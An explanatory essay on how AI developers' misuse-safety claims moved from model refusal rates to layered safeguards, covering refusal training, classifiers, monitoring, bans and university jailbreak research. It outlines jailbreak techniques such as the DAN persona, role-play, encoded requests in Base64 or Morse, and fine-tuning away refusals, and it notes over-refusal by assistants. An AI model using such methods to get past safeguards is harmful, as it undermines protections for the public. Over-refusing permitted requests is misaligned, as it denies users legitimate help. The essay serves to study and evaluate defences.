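# How AI developers' safety claims moved from model refusals to layered safeguards against misuse

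## Refusals, jailbreaks and the other safeguards around a model

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to whatever a user types. Companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google train these models on enormous collections of text, and those collections hold a good deal that could hurt people: how pathogens spread, how explosives work, how intruders break into computers. So when a company releases a model it also makes claims about misuse, often in a *system card*, the document a developer publishes with a model on its risks, tests and safeguards. In 2022 those claims leaned on how often the model refused harmful requests. By 2025 the leading developers were writing that some users will get past the refusals, and were pointing to other protections around the model. (They had admitted much earlier that refusals could fail, so nobody should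 picture a sudden conversion.)

Judging either kind of claim requires some knowledge of how refusals work and of what else can keep a user from getting a dangerous answer.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model is first trained to predict the next word across the developer's whole collection of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a recipe for bread or instructions for a bomb, and has no rule about which it should continue. Later, in *refusal training*, the developer trains the model to decline requests that the developer has ruled out.

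One method is imitation. People write good answers, some of them refusals, and the developer trains the model to produce similar text. In the better-known method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters rank several answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then adjusts the main model, over many rounds of trial and error, towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer teaches refusals through its instructions to the raters. If it tells them to rank a refusal above a helpful answer whenever someone asks how to make a poison, the main model is rewarded for refusing such requests and not for helping with them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes essentially this procedure.

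In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model instead of people to rate answers for harmfulness. They gave harmful prompts to an assistant that would help with anything, had it criticise and rewrite its answers according to a short written principle, and trained it on the rewrites. They then had a model pick the better of two answers according to such a principle, and trained a reward model on the picks. People still rated helpfulness, but roughly ten principles replaced the human labels for harm, whereas RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels.

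Either way, the model learns whatever the ratings reward, including mistakes. An earlier Anthropic assistant often evaded controversial questions, and after one objectionable question it could keep evading for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attributed this to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive answers. Such evasion is a form of *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless or legitimate request. Over-refusal matters when reading refusal statistics, because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a perfect record on harmful requests.

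*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a newer training method that scores each answer twice on a scale from 0 to 1. The score *s* measures how well the answer follows the safety policy, and *h* measures how much it helps the user. The reward is their product, *r = h × s*. In an invented example, a complete answer to a dangerous question might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt "I can't help with that" might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2. A general overview that omits the dangerous details and points to a legitimate source might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, the highest of the three. Training on this reward pushes the model towards partial, harmless help. Counting refusals may then miss some safe answers, because they no longer look like refusals.

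### Why the result is a tendency and not a lock

These procedures adjust billions of numbers, the model's parameters or *weights*, until refusals become very likely after prompts that resemble the ones in training. No one writes code that halts the program when a question concerns nerve agents. The training leaves the model's capabilities more or less unchanged. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, acknowledges that current safety training changes surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities.

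Yuan and colleagues compared two prompts that ask for the same technical details of a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise, but refused the one that opens by bluntly asking how to light the material. OpenAI had trained o3 to respond to the apparent intent of the person asking, which depends on wording that the person can easily change.

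A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker may rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking steps or place it in another context, such as a story. The most worrying kind is the *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on most questions in a forbidden domain. Attackers using ordinary jailbreaks have to find a new one for each question, but once they discover a universal jailbreak, or find one that someone else has posted online, they can reuse it on most other questions in the domain with little extra effort.

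Developers add known jailbreaks to the training data. The Frontier Model Forum calls the result a cat-and-mouse dynamic and warns that heavy patching tends to produce over-refusal. Researchers have not settled on a better way to train refusals either. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three methods on three models and found none that spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and leaving the behaviour open to correction by small edits. The models had only eight or nine billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems.

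### One request, from login to ban

Suppose a man with no laboratory training wants to grow a dangerous bacterium and asks a hosted assistant for help. A hosted assistant is a model that runs on the developer's own computers and that users reach over the internet. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines the defences a hypothetical developer could use against this kind of misuse. Real services now have most of the same defences, though they rarely apply all of them to every request.

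The man first needs an account. *Access control* is any rule on who may use a model or a capability, such as identity checks or approved-user programmes. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the identity check is mainly meant to make it harder for a person who loses one account to open another. A developer can also reserve some capabilities for people it has vetted. OpenAI lets selected life-science institutions get more detailed answers on *dual-use* topics, those with both legitimate and harmful applications, but still blocks anything to do with weaponisation. The man has an ordinary account, so he doesn't get the more detailed answers.

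A *classifier* is a separate model that checks what users send or what the main model writes, and can block or flag it. An input classifier checks a user's question before it reaches the main model. It would probably block and log a plain request for help with a bioweapon, but it could let the request through if the user disguised it as dialogue for a novel.

Now the main model gets the prompt, and its refusal training either works or doesn't. Say it doesn't, and the model begins to write.

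Another classifier reads the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one that reads the text as it streams out, so it can cut the reply off partway. In that design, the input classifier also looks for attempts to fool the output classifier. Because an answer in code words can look innocent on its own, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a classifier that judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The newer design saves money by sending only flagged content to the expensive check. OpenAI can also delay a suspicious user's answer while it runs further checks, according to its developer pages, and if a check fails, the user sees none of the answer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains to customers that a delay does not mean the user has done anything wrong.

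If a harmful answer gets past the earlier safeguards, the developer can't take it back, but it can still analyse the logged conversations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, which can expose behaviour that looks like a violation only when the interactions are considered together. This might catch a user who splits a harmful project into forty questions that each look harmless.

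The next safeguard is *enforcement*, meaning action against users after detection. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that suspends a user's account, then warns the user, then bans them, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. Enforcement is more complicated when the user reaches the model through another company's app. OpenAI sends that company errors and a warning email, and if the dangerous requests continue, usually past seven days, it cuts off the whole company's access to the model. To avoid this, the company can attach an identifier to each of its users so that OpenAI can block one person. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* acknowledges that the monitoring occasionally flags legitimate security research, and offers an appeal.

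*Layered safeguards*, or defence in depth, combine several protections so that misuse must get past all of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Second Key Update*, an interim supplement to the International AI Safety Report, that if one safeguard fails, the others may still succeed. Whether one trick can defeat several of them together is a separate and important question. The timing of safeguards also deserves more attention than it usually gets. Classifiers and refusals can stop a user before they read an answer, whereas log review and bans come afterwards and protect only against the user's next question. This later protection is of some use against a project that needs weeks of questions, but of very little use when the user needs only a single dangerous fact.

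Developers use their full set of safeguards only on some topics. Many tie the stronger safeguards to a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised to add them. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the baseline includes training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the next level adds real-time classifiers for the same narrow set of topics.

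Nearly every step in this sequence depends on the request passing through the developer's computers. It doesn't if the man uses an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, on his own machine. The developer then has no account to check or ban and no log to review, and no classifier runs unless the man installs it. Meta publishes classifiers that a business can put around a model it hosts, but someone running the model himself can leave them off. The only safeguards that remain are those built into the weights, which are the refusal training and any gaps in the model's knowledge left by filtering its training data. He can also undo the refusals by training the model further, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that this sometimes takes just dozens of harmful examples. Someone who stole a model's weights could do the same, which is why Anthropic counts protecting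 its weights among its safeguards.

### Misuse and accidental harm

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Harm can also be accidental, as when an ordinary user asks about a medicine, or about her own despair, and gets a bad answer. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between preventing misuse and preventing malfunctions. Developers often report on both kinds of harm with the same statistic, the refusal rate, which is the share of a fixed set of harmful prompts that the model declines.

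The refusal rate can be good evidence about accidents, because ordinary users aren't trying to beat the safeguards. If the test prompts resemble what these users really type, the average over the test is a fair estimate of how often they will get an answer the developer has ruled out. The refusal rate covers only part of the problem, though, because it doesn't measure how often the model answers innocent questions with confident falsehoods.

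Unlike the average user, the man with the bacterium picks his prompts and tries another when one fails. If a model refuses 99 per cent of the time, and each new wording has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, his chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, after 100 wordings and about 95 per cent after 300. Real attempts aren't independent. Some requests may fail however he words them, but he can also learn from his failures and copy other people's successes. The calculation shows only that a 99 per cent refusal rate offers little protection against somebody persistent. It does offer some protection against people who ask once, in plain words, and give up, and there may be many of them.

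The effort it takes to get past the safeguards is a better measure for misuse than the refusal rate. Developers estimate it by *red teaming*, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an adversary would. Clymer and colleagues propose paying a red team to extract answers to a set of harmful requests, then plotting each member's hours against the number of requests fulfilled. Each time the service would have banned a tester, the evaluators add to that tester's hours the time it would take to get a new account. The curve therefore covers the whole service, including bans, which no refusal rate can do.

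### Four questions for a developer's document

System cards and launch posts differ in length and in candour. These questions make them comparable:

1. What does the developer call safe, the model or the service?
2. What number supports the claim?
3. What failure does the developer admit?
4. What does the developer say will happen when a refusal fails?

A *model-level claim* is a statement that the model itself behaves safely. For example, a developer might say, "Our new model declines 99 per cent of requests for dangerous information." A *system-level claim* is a statement that the whole service, with its filters, rules and monitoring, keeps risk low. Here a developer might say, "Some users will find ways past the model's refusals, but our classifiers, identity checks and account bans keep the risk of serious misuse low."

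The model-level sentence includes a number that implies a 1 per cent failure rate, but it omits who wrote the requests, how many tries they had and what happens when the model fails. In the system-level sentence, the developer openly admits the failure and names what comes next. This sentence is more candid, but it is also harder to disprove because it contains no number.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. "Low risk" means little unless the developer specifies an attacker. A red team can test a claim that the risk is low from, for example, a lone novice with a few weeks to spend.

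## What developers said at launch, January 2022 to July 2023

In January 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained with human feedback to do what users asked. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a blog post from that March, reports that developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3. It attributes this partly to customers preferring models that are less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text. This claim is about the model itself, and the post gives no figure for it. Users can also instruct a model to do something harmful, so somebody has to decide how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, a problem OpenAI partly acknowledges in a footnote. This problem remained when OpenAI used much the same training method for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

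### Safeguards around the model came first

OpenAI reported far more about what happened when people misused its models. The March post covers almost two years of selling access to GPT-3, and later to the code-writing model Codex, through an *API*. This is an interface that lets other companies' programs send text to a model and get text back. OpenAI had started with small groups of users, reviewed what customers planned to build, limited how much text they could generate and how fast, and examined incidents afterwards. It had also detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3.

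The post's best-known sentence is that there is "no silver bullet for responsible deployment". OpenAI was writing about deployment as a whole, not specifically admitting that users can get past refusals. It argued that every stage of intervention has limits, so a developer has to act at all of them. OpenAI was describing defence in depth, without using the term, sixteen months before the university attack papers of July 2023.

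OpenAI also said it had capped the length of GPT-3's output because it expected propagandists to generate long misleading articles. A pilot study of long-form text found that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the bigger risk. The misuse it caught in practice included spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies.

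By the time of the post, OpenAI had also ended the waiting list for its API, which had served as an access control, because it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. The public evidence for that confidence was thin. The figure of "hundreds" came without a denominator, and nobody outside the company could tell how many misusers it had missed.

*Best practices for deploying language models*, a joint statement published by OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs in June 2022, has separate headings for misuse and unintentional harm. Against misuse, the companies recommend publishing rules and enforcing them through measures such as rate limits, content filtering, approving applications before they go live and monitoring for unusual activity. They list learning from human feedback, the technique behind most refusals, under unintentional harm. They admit that in some cases no amount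 of prevention can remove all potential for such harm, and they give no numbers. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft contributed statements of support, and Anthropic's refers to "significant inherent safety issues" in large language models.

These two documents show that in mid-2022 the developers' public advice on misuse was mostly about the service. Developers put more emphasis on the model's own behaviour over the following year, when their products became chatbots that anyone could try. Their safety claims therefore did not simply move from model refusals to layered safeguards.

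### ChatGPT and its first users

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone with an account. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* quoted Sam Altman, the company's co-founder, calling it an "early demo of what's possible". OpenAI (2022) said in the opening paragraph of its launch post that the chatbot could reject inappropriate requests. Under "Limitations", it wrote that ChatGPT would still sometimes respond to harmful instructions. It used a classifier, the Moderation API, to warn about or block certain kinds of unsafe content, but expected it to miss some of that content and flag some harmless text. OpenAI credited human-feedback training with "substantial reductions" in harmful and untruthful output, but gave no figure.

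OpenAI made the admission on the first day, when it also had a safeguard other than refusal in place. The admission was easy to find, since VentureBeat's launch coverage, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, repeated it.

When OpenAI asked for feedback, it was particularly interested in harmful outputs that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", which meant accidents rather than misuse. It also welcomed reports of novel risks, which could include attackers' methods, and ran a contest with up to $500 in API credits as the prize. The focus on ordinary use was reasonable for a chatbot's first mass audience, but evidence collected that way would give little idea of how well the refusals held up against somebody trying to break them.

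Within days of ChatGPT's release, users were posting jailbreaks, which they could write without a laboratory or any knowledge of how the model worked. Many presented the forbidden request as fiction or gave the chatbot a character to play. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a newsletter article from about a week after the launch, describes a large number of tweets from people testing ChatGPT's limits, with results it calls sometimes great and sometimes troubling. A million people had signed up by then. The best-known jailbreak asked ChatGPT to become "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a persona without the usual restrictions. By the time GPT-4 was released, DAN was familiar enough that the law firm Morrison Foerster explained it to clients in a briefing, *GPT-4 Release*.

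In its list of ChatGPT's limitations, OpenAI also warned that the model was sensitive to small changes in wording and to repeated attempts at the same prompt. It might claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly after a slight rephrasing. OpenAI presented this as a flaw in quality, but it would also matter for misuse if refusals were similarly sensitive, because a user could then get past one by rewording or repeating the request.

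### How OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) does not disclose the model's size, its data or most of its training method, citing competition and safety. The system card gives more detail about refusals and shows how much work went into them.

OpenAI began with the usual stages of imitation and human-feedback training, and told its raters to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. The resulting behavior was brittle. The model sometimes misbehaved where the raters' instructions had been vague, and it also refused innocent requests and hedged too much. A rater's ranking gives limited guidance because it records which answer the rater preferred but not why.

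To get a finer signal, OpenAI added *rule-based reward models*. Despite the name, these are not separately trained models. Each is GPT-4 itself, working from written instructions as a classifier, and it operates during training. The procedure runs as follows:

1. OpenAI collects prompts, mostly from real users who have consented, and adds others from red teamers, existing datasets and models. Classifiers and human reviewers sort the prompts into categories, so that OpenAI knows which ones request harmful content and which are safe.
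2. The model in training answers a prompt.
3. The GPT-4 classifier receives the answer, usually with the prompt, and a rubric that a person has written. It picks the description that fits. A simple rubric might offer a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (an evasive one, say), an answer with disallowed content, and a safe answer that isn't a refusal.
4. That choice becomes a reward. On prompts known to be harmful, OpenAI rewards refusal. On prompts known to be safe, it rewards answering.
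5. The training algorithm adjusts the model towards answers that earn more of this reward and of the ordinary reward from human rankings, added together.

The real rubrics could be very specific. One that OpenAI published has eighteen options. The first covers only a short apology that begins with "I", says the model can't comply and gives no reasons. A refusal that mentions the law or OpenAI's policies belongs in a different category.

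The two rewards can conflict, since raters may have preferred a fluent answer to a curt refusal. OpenAI rewrote some of the conflicting ranking data and calculated how heavily to weight the classifier's reward. As a hypothetical example, suppose the ordinary reward model gives 3 points to a fluent answer about making a poison and 1 point to a refusal, while the rule-based classifier gives 0 to the answer and 1 to the refusal. With a weight *w* on the classifier, the answer earns 3 and the refusal earns 1 + *w*, so the training favours refusing only if *w* is greater than 2.

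OpenAI took three further steps. It added artificial examples of the desired refusals to the imitation stage, so that the model would refuse this way often enough for later training to reward it. It had models rewrite forbidden requests into nearly identical allowed ones, and used the classifier to check that GPT-4 didn't refuse those. It also paid raters to try to get around the refusals, then trained on their rankings. OpenAI reports that this last step made the model more robust but didn't fully solve jailbreaks.

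The method resembles Anthropic's use of written principles in place of human labels for harm, which Bai and colleagues had described a few months earlier. It shares that method's weakness, because the classifier can reward good behaviour only on the prompts that OpenAI thought to include. OpenAI designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English, and warned that it hadn't robustly tested them in other languages. In a later revision of the card, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 sometimes let users generate images through Morse code requests that it refused in plain English, a gap that software engineer Shane Jones had found.

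### What the 82 per cent figure measures

OpenAI announced in the launch post that, after this training, GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. This became the most quoted safety number of the period. It is a relative reduction, measured on prompts that OpenAI chose to be challenging, and covers content such as hate speech and advice on crime. Working out how often GPT-4 still answered requires GPT-3.5's rate, which OpenAI showed only as bars in a chart.

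The system card also reports that GPT-4 handled sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, in line with OpenAI's policies 29 per cent more often than GPT-3.5, and that it produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time on the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, against 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5. The toxicity test gives a model sentence fragments from the web, drawn from a set of 100,000, and measures how often it continues them in toxic language. It includes no requests for help with a crime and no attempts to defeat a refusal. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 will seldom be abusive to an ordinary user, but almost no evidence of how it responds to a determined attacker.

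Human judges preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2 per cent of a set of real user prompts. OpenAI had already filtered out prompts with disallowed or sensitive content, so the comparison did not test refusals.

The 82 per cent figure is the one that bears on misuse, and it is worth working out how much protection it represents. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Take an illustrative starting rate, which is not OpenAI's: GPT-3.5 answers 10 per cent of disallowed requests. An 82 per cent cut leaves GPT-4 answering 1.8 per cent. Someone who rephrases a request 50 times then has a chance of

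1 − (1 − 0.018)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60,

or about 60 per cent. Against the older model it would have been over 99 per cent. Another way to see the improvement is by the average number of attempts before a success, which is 1/*p*. It rises from 10 to about 56. An 82 per cent cut, whatever the starting rate, makes this kind of attacker do roughly five and a half times as much work.

Assuming independence is again a simplification. ChatGPT is known to be sensitive to wording, which suggests that blind rephrasing helps a user somewhat, though probably less than the formula implies.

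Monitoring could reduce the risk further by limiting the number of attempts. If OpenAI banned the user after five attempts, his chance of success at 1.8 per cent per attempt would be about 9 per cent. At the older model's 10 per cent per attempt, it would be 41 per cent even with the ban. These figures generously assume that OpenAI notices every attempt and that he can't open another account. Refusals and monitoring make each other more useful, because frequent refusals force a misuser to keep trying, which gives monitoring more chances to catch him.

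### "For now"

OpenAI knew that GPT-4's refusals could fail, and it published examples in the model's system card. One jailbreak asked the model to answer twice, once as itself and once as an opposite character. GPT-4 refused as itself but complied as the character in the same reply. Another attack used the *system message*, the text a business uses to set the model's role before a conversation starts. OpenAI called this one of the most effective attacks at the time. The card also includes seven pairs of answers meant to illustrate harmful content before and after the safety work. In one pair, the finished model produced a veiled version of an antisemitic statement.

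In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that its work on the model had made bad behaviour harder to elicit, but that doing so was still possible and jailbreaks still existed. It said that making such interventions extremely reliable would be critical as AI systems became riskier, and that "for now" it was important to complement them with techniques like monitoring for abuse.

The most natural reading of those two words is that refusals are the real solution but haven't been perfected yet, and that monitoring fills the gap in the meantime. A developer who believes this will focus on training, report progress as a falling rate of bad answers, and expect the other safeguards to matter less as that rate approaches zero. Consistent with this reading, OpenAI writes in the system card that model-level safety "reduces the burden" on other safeguards, such as monitoring and classifiers built into the product.

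Other passages in the card count against reading the layers as a stopgap. Its conclusion repeats the launch post's argument with small changes. OpenAI now applies the goal of extreme reliability to "these and other interventions" rather than to the model alone, and it puts the words "even now" before its recommendation of usage policies and monitoring. It then advises other developers to adopt several levels of defence because models are becoming more powerful and more widely used. If that is right, the need for layers grows with time.

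OpenAI also saw that refusals were a poor fit for some problems even when they worked. A refusal trained into the model affects every product built on it, while the right behaviour depends on context. "I will kill you" is unacceptable from a chatbot for children but may be fine in a thriller. A business can adjust a filter for its own product far more easily than it can retrain GPT-4. OpenAI also acknowledged in the card that GPT-4 still had a latent potential to generate harmful content after fine-tuning. Harmless abilities remained too, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before human-feedback training as after it.

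The stopgap reading therefore fits the launch post well but the system card only in part. Neither document contains the stronger admission that refusals might never become reliable enough to be the main defense against a determined misuser.

OpenAI said it also used automated classifiers and human reviewers to look for violations. A user who repeatedly sent forbidden prompts could get a warning, then a suspension, and in severe cases a ban. OpenAI didn't report what share of misuse these systems caught or how long it took to ban somebody. More than 50 outside experts had tested early and in-development versions of GPT-4 since August 2022. The only test of the launch version that the card dates was an internal exercise on 10 March, four days before the release. The experts were looking for dangerous behaviour in the model, not testing whether a customer could misuse it undetected.

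### Claude, and two uses of a number

Anthropic opened its assistant Claude to businesses on the day GPT-4 came out. *Introducing Claude* (2023) presents the product as the result of research into "helpful, honest, and harmless" AI systems, and reports that early customers found it much less likely to produce harmful outputs. It gives no safety figures, reports no jailbreaks and does not explain how Anthropic would respond to customers who misused the model. Businesses had to request access, and Anthropic had chosen its first partners with some care, but the company did not present these limits on access as protection against misuse. Of all the documents here, this one comes closest to a purely model-level claim. It also contains the least about safety, and much of it consists of testimonials.

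Three weeks later, on 5 April, OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), a general statement for the public. OpenAI promised to build safety into its system "at all levels" and conceded that it couldn't predict every way people would abuse its technology. It argued that offering models through its own services let it watch for misuse and act on it. As an example of *enforcement* with an outside body, OpenAI uses third-party software to detect known child sexual abuse material when somebody tries to upload it to its image tools, and reports it to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children. Control over access was looser, since users had to be at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's approval, but the company was still looking into ways to verify this.

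OpenAI's April statement gives the 82 per cent figure in a section on protecting children, in the same sentence as a "robust system to monitor for abuse". To OpenAI's credit, this puts a model-level number next to a system-level safeguard. But GPT-4's product page had specified that the result came from OpenAI's internal evaluations, and the April statement omits this. It also doesn't mention jailbreaks anywhere. A parent could easily take "82% less likely" as a prediction about what a teenager would see, when the figure compared two models on a test that OpenAI had written.

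Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July and opened a public website for it in the United States and Britain. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) reported that the new model was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. Anthropic tested the models on a large set of harmful prompts with automatic scoring, and staff regularly checked the results by hand. It is unclear what "2x better" means, but Anthropic probably meant that the rate of harmful responses had halved, for example from 10 to 5 per cent. The rate of harmless responses couldn't have doubled if it was already 90 per cent. Anthropic published neither model's rate. If an attacker's attempts are independent, halving the rate of harmful responses doubles the average number of attempts he needs to get one.

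In the next sentence of the announcement, Anthropic conceded that "no model is immune from jailbreaks". This is the plainest admission in any of these launch posts, and it came before the best-known university attack paper, which appeared later that month. Anthropic then pointed to its training techniques and red teaming, which are both work on the model itself, but named no classifier, ban or other safeguard for cases where that work failed. It also warned users that Claude could generate inappropriate responses and that they shouldn't rely on it where health or well-being was at stake, but those warnings addressed accidents rather than misuse.

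### Headlines and limitations

Set side by side, the documents answer the four questions like this:

| Document | What the developer calls safe | Number | Failure it admits | What happens when a refusal fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misuse post, March 2022 | The service | "Hundreds" of misusers stopped | Every stage has limits | Usage review, rate limits, detection |
| OpenAI and others, June 2022 | The service | None | Some unintended harm may remain | Filters, monitoring, app approval |
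| OpenAI, ChatGPT, November 2022 | Mostly the model | None | Sometimes follows harmful instructions | An error-prone filter |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 post, March 2023 | Mostly the model | 82% fewer disallowed answers | Jailbreaks | Monitoring, "for now" |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 system card | Both | 82%; 0.73% toxic against 6.48% | Jailbreaks, brittle safeguards | Classifiers, warnings, bans |
| Anthropic, Claude, March 2023 | The model | None | None | Not stated |
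| OpenAI, safety post, April 2023 | Both | 82% | Unforeseen abuse | Monitoring and action on misuse |
| Anthropic, Claude 2, July 2023 | The model | "2x better" | Jailbreaks | Not stated |

"Refusals make the model safe" is close to a fair summary of developers' headline claims from November 2022 onwards. OpenAI led GPT-4's product page with "safer and more useful responses", supported this with the 82 per cent figure, and left adversarial prompts to a list of limitations further down. Somebody who read only the top of each launch page would have thought that safety was a property of the model and was improving quickly.

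These documents all support the claim that refusals make a model safer, and OpenAI's evidence for it was real, though produced in-house. It would be unfair to say the companies believed refusals were enough to make a model safe, and more unfair to OpenAI than to Anthropic. OpenAI admitted on the day it launched ChatGPT that refusals would sometimes fail. Before ChatGPT, it had already run filters and suspended customers, and it told other developers to do the same.

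The better criticism is that the developers mostly measured the model rather than the safeguards around it. Every percentage in the table describes the model, and the only figure for a safeguard outside it is OpenAI's "hundreds" of misusers, from a year before GPT-4. The developers may have had an innocent reason, because running a fixed set of prompts through two models is easy, while counting the misuse that a monitoring system has missed is very hard. But when a developer wrote that monitoring would make up for the limits of refusals, readers could check how much the refusals had improved but had to trust that the monitoring worked.

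## University findings on why refusal training fails, 2023 and 2024

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it recommended monitoring "for now", which left open whether more training would eventually make refusals reliable. University researchers studied that question through 2023 and 2024. Developers have since replaced the models the researchers attacked, so the attacks' reported success rates don't describe current models. The researchers' explanations remain more useful, because most of them concern how developers train refusals and would apply to any model trained the same way.

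### A problem inherited from image recognition

Earlier work on image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, gave the researchers reason to be pessimistic. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong name. Other researchers spent the next decade proposing defences, and most of these failed soon after somebody attacked them seriously. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and defeated six completely and one in part. Two years later Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more. The inventors had often tested their defences against existing attacks, but not against an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

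In July 2023 Zou and colleagues extended this line of work to chatbots, using an automated search to find inputs that made ChatGPT, Bard, Claude and Llama 2 answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Their paper is the best-known university study of such attacks from this period.

The comparison with image recognition has limits. Someone who attacks an image classifier wants it to make a mistake, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot wants a competent answer that the model can already give. Many jailbreaks are also written in readable language and can be reused on different questions. The failures in image recognition therefore don't prove that chatbots can't be defended, but they do suggest asking whether the people who tested a new safeguard knew how it worked and had time to adapt their attacks.

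### Two reasons refusals give way

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for jailbreaks. One is *competing objectives*. Developers train a single model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a request in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing text that would be very unusual at that point. The model can't satisfy all its training at once, so it sometimes answers a request it was trained to refuse.

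To check this, the researchers changed one part of an attack and kept the rest. The original attack set conditions on the wording of the answer to make a refusal awkward, and it worked on 25 per cent of harmful requests to GPT-4. When the researchers reversed the conditions to favour the usual wording of a refusal, the attack worked on none.

The other explanation is *mismatched generalization*. A model's original training covers a much wider variety of text than its refusal training, so the model can have abilities that the refusal training never covered. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, and it answered 34 per cent of harmful requests in that form. OpenAI had probably not thought to include such requests in GPT-4's refusal training. The paper lists Morse code among other disguises that can work the same way.

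Wei and his co-authors then tried 30 methods, including a control that simply asked, on 32 harmful requests. They took or adapted all of these from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, so the developers had already had a chance to train against them. They read and labelled the answers by hand. The percentages are the share of requests that got an on-topic answer:

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
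|---|---|---|
| Asking plainly | 3% | 0% |
| Best jailbreak from a public sharing site | 75% | 9% |
| Best method overall | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The top row shows what a refusal rate normally measures. GPT-4 declined nearly every request when the researchers asked plainly, and answered nearly every one when they used the best attack on the same requests. The best attacks did about as well on 317 further requests that the researchers hadn't seen while designing the attacks, succeeding on 93 per cent with GPT-4 and 89 per cent with Claude.

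These figures measure how often attacks bypassed refusals, not whether the answers made harm possible. An on-topic but wrong answer still counted as a success, though Wei and colleagues thought many of the answers looked informative.

Anthropic seems to have patched Claude v1.3 by training it to refuse harmful role play, and every attack based purely on role play failed. Claude even over-refused, rejecting a harmless test question posed inside one of those attacks. Yet each of the 32 requests still got through with some other method. A developer's claim to have trained its model against known jailbreaks may be true, but it is little evidence that the model will resist new ones.

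### Why scale alone would not help

*Jailbroken* argues that these faults won't disappear as models get larger and more capable, and gives a different reason for each.

Competing objectives come from what the training rewards. For InstructGPT, whose method GPT-4 inherited, OpenAI did not maximise the human-feedback reward alone. Roughly, it maximised

reward − *a* × (drift from the original model) − *b* × (error in predicting ordinary text),

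where *a* and *b* set the size of two penalties. The penalties keep the model fluent and useful. They also mean that the training trades safety against other goals, and a larger network trained on the same formula makes the same kind of trade.

Mismatched generalization can get worse with scale, because a larger model has more abilities for the refusal training to cover. Requests written in Base64 failed as an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it mostly couldn't interpret them, while GPT-4 could and often complied. However, the most effective role-play jailbreak worked on 75 per cent of requests to GPT-4, compared with 97 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

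The paper therefore recommends what it calls *safety-capability parity*, meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't read an encoding won't flag a harmful request written in it. This is a problem for developers who want to run a small, cheap classifier beside a large model, so the paper's warning applies to some layered safeguards as well as to refusals.

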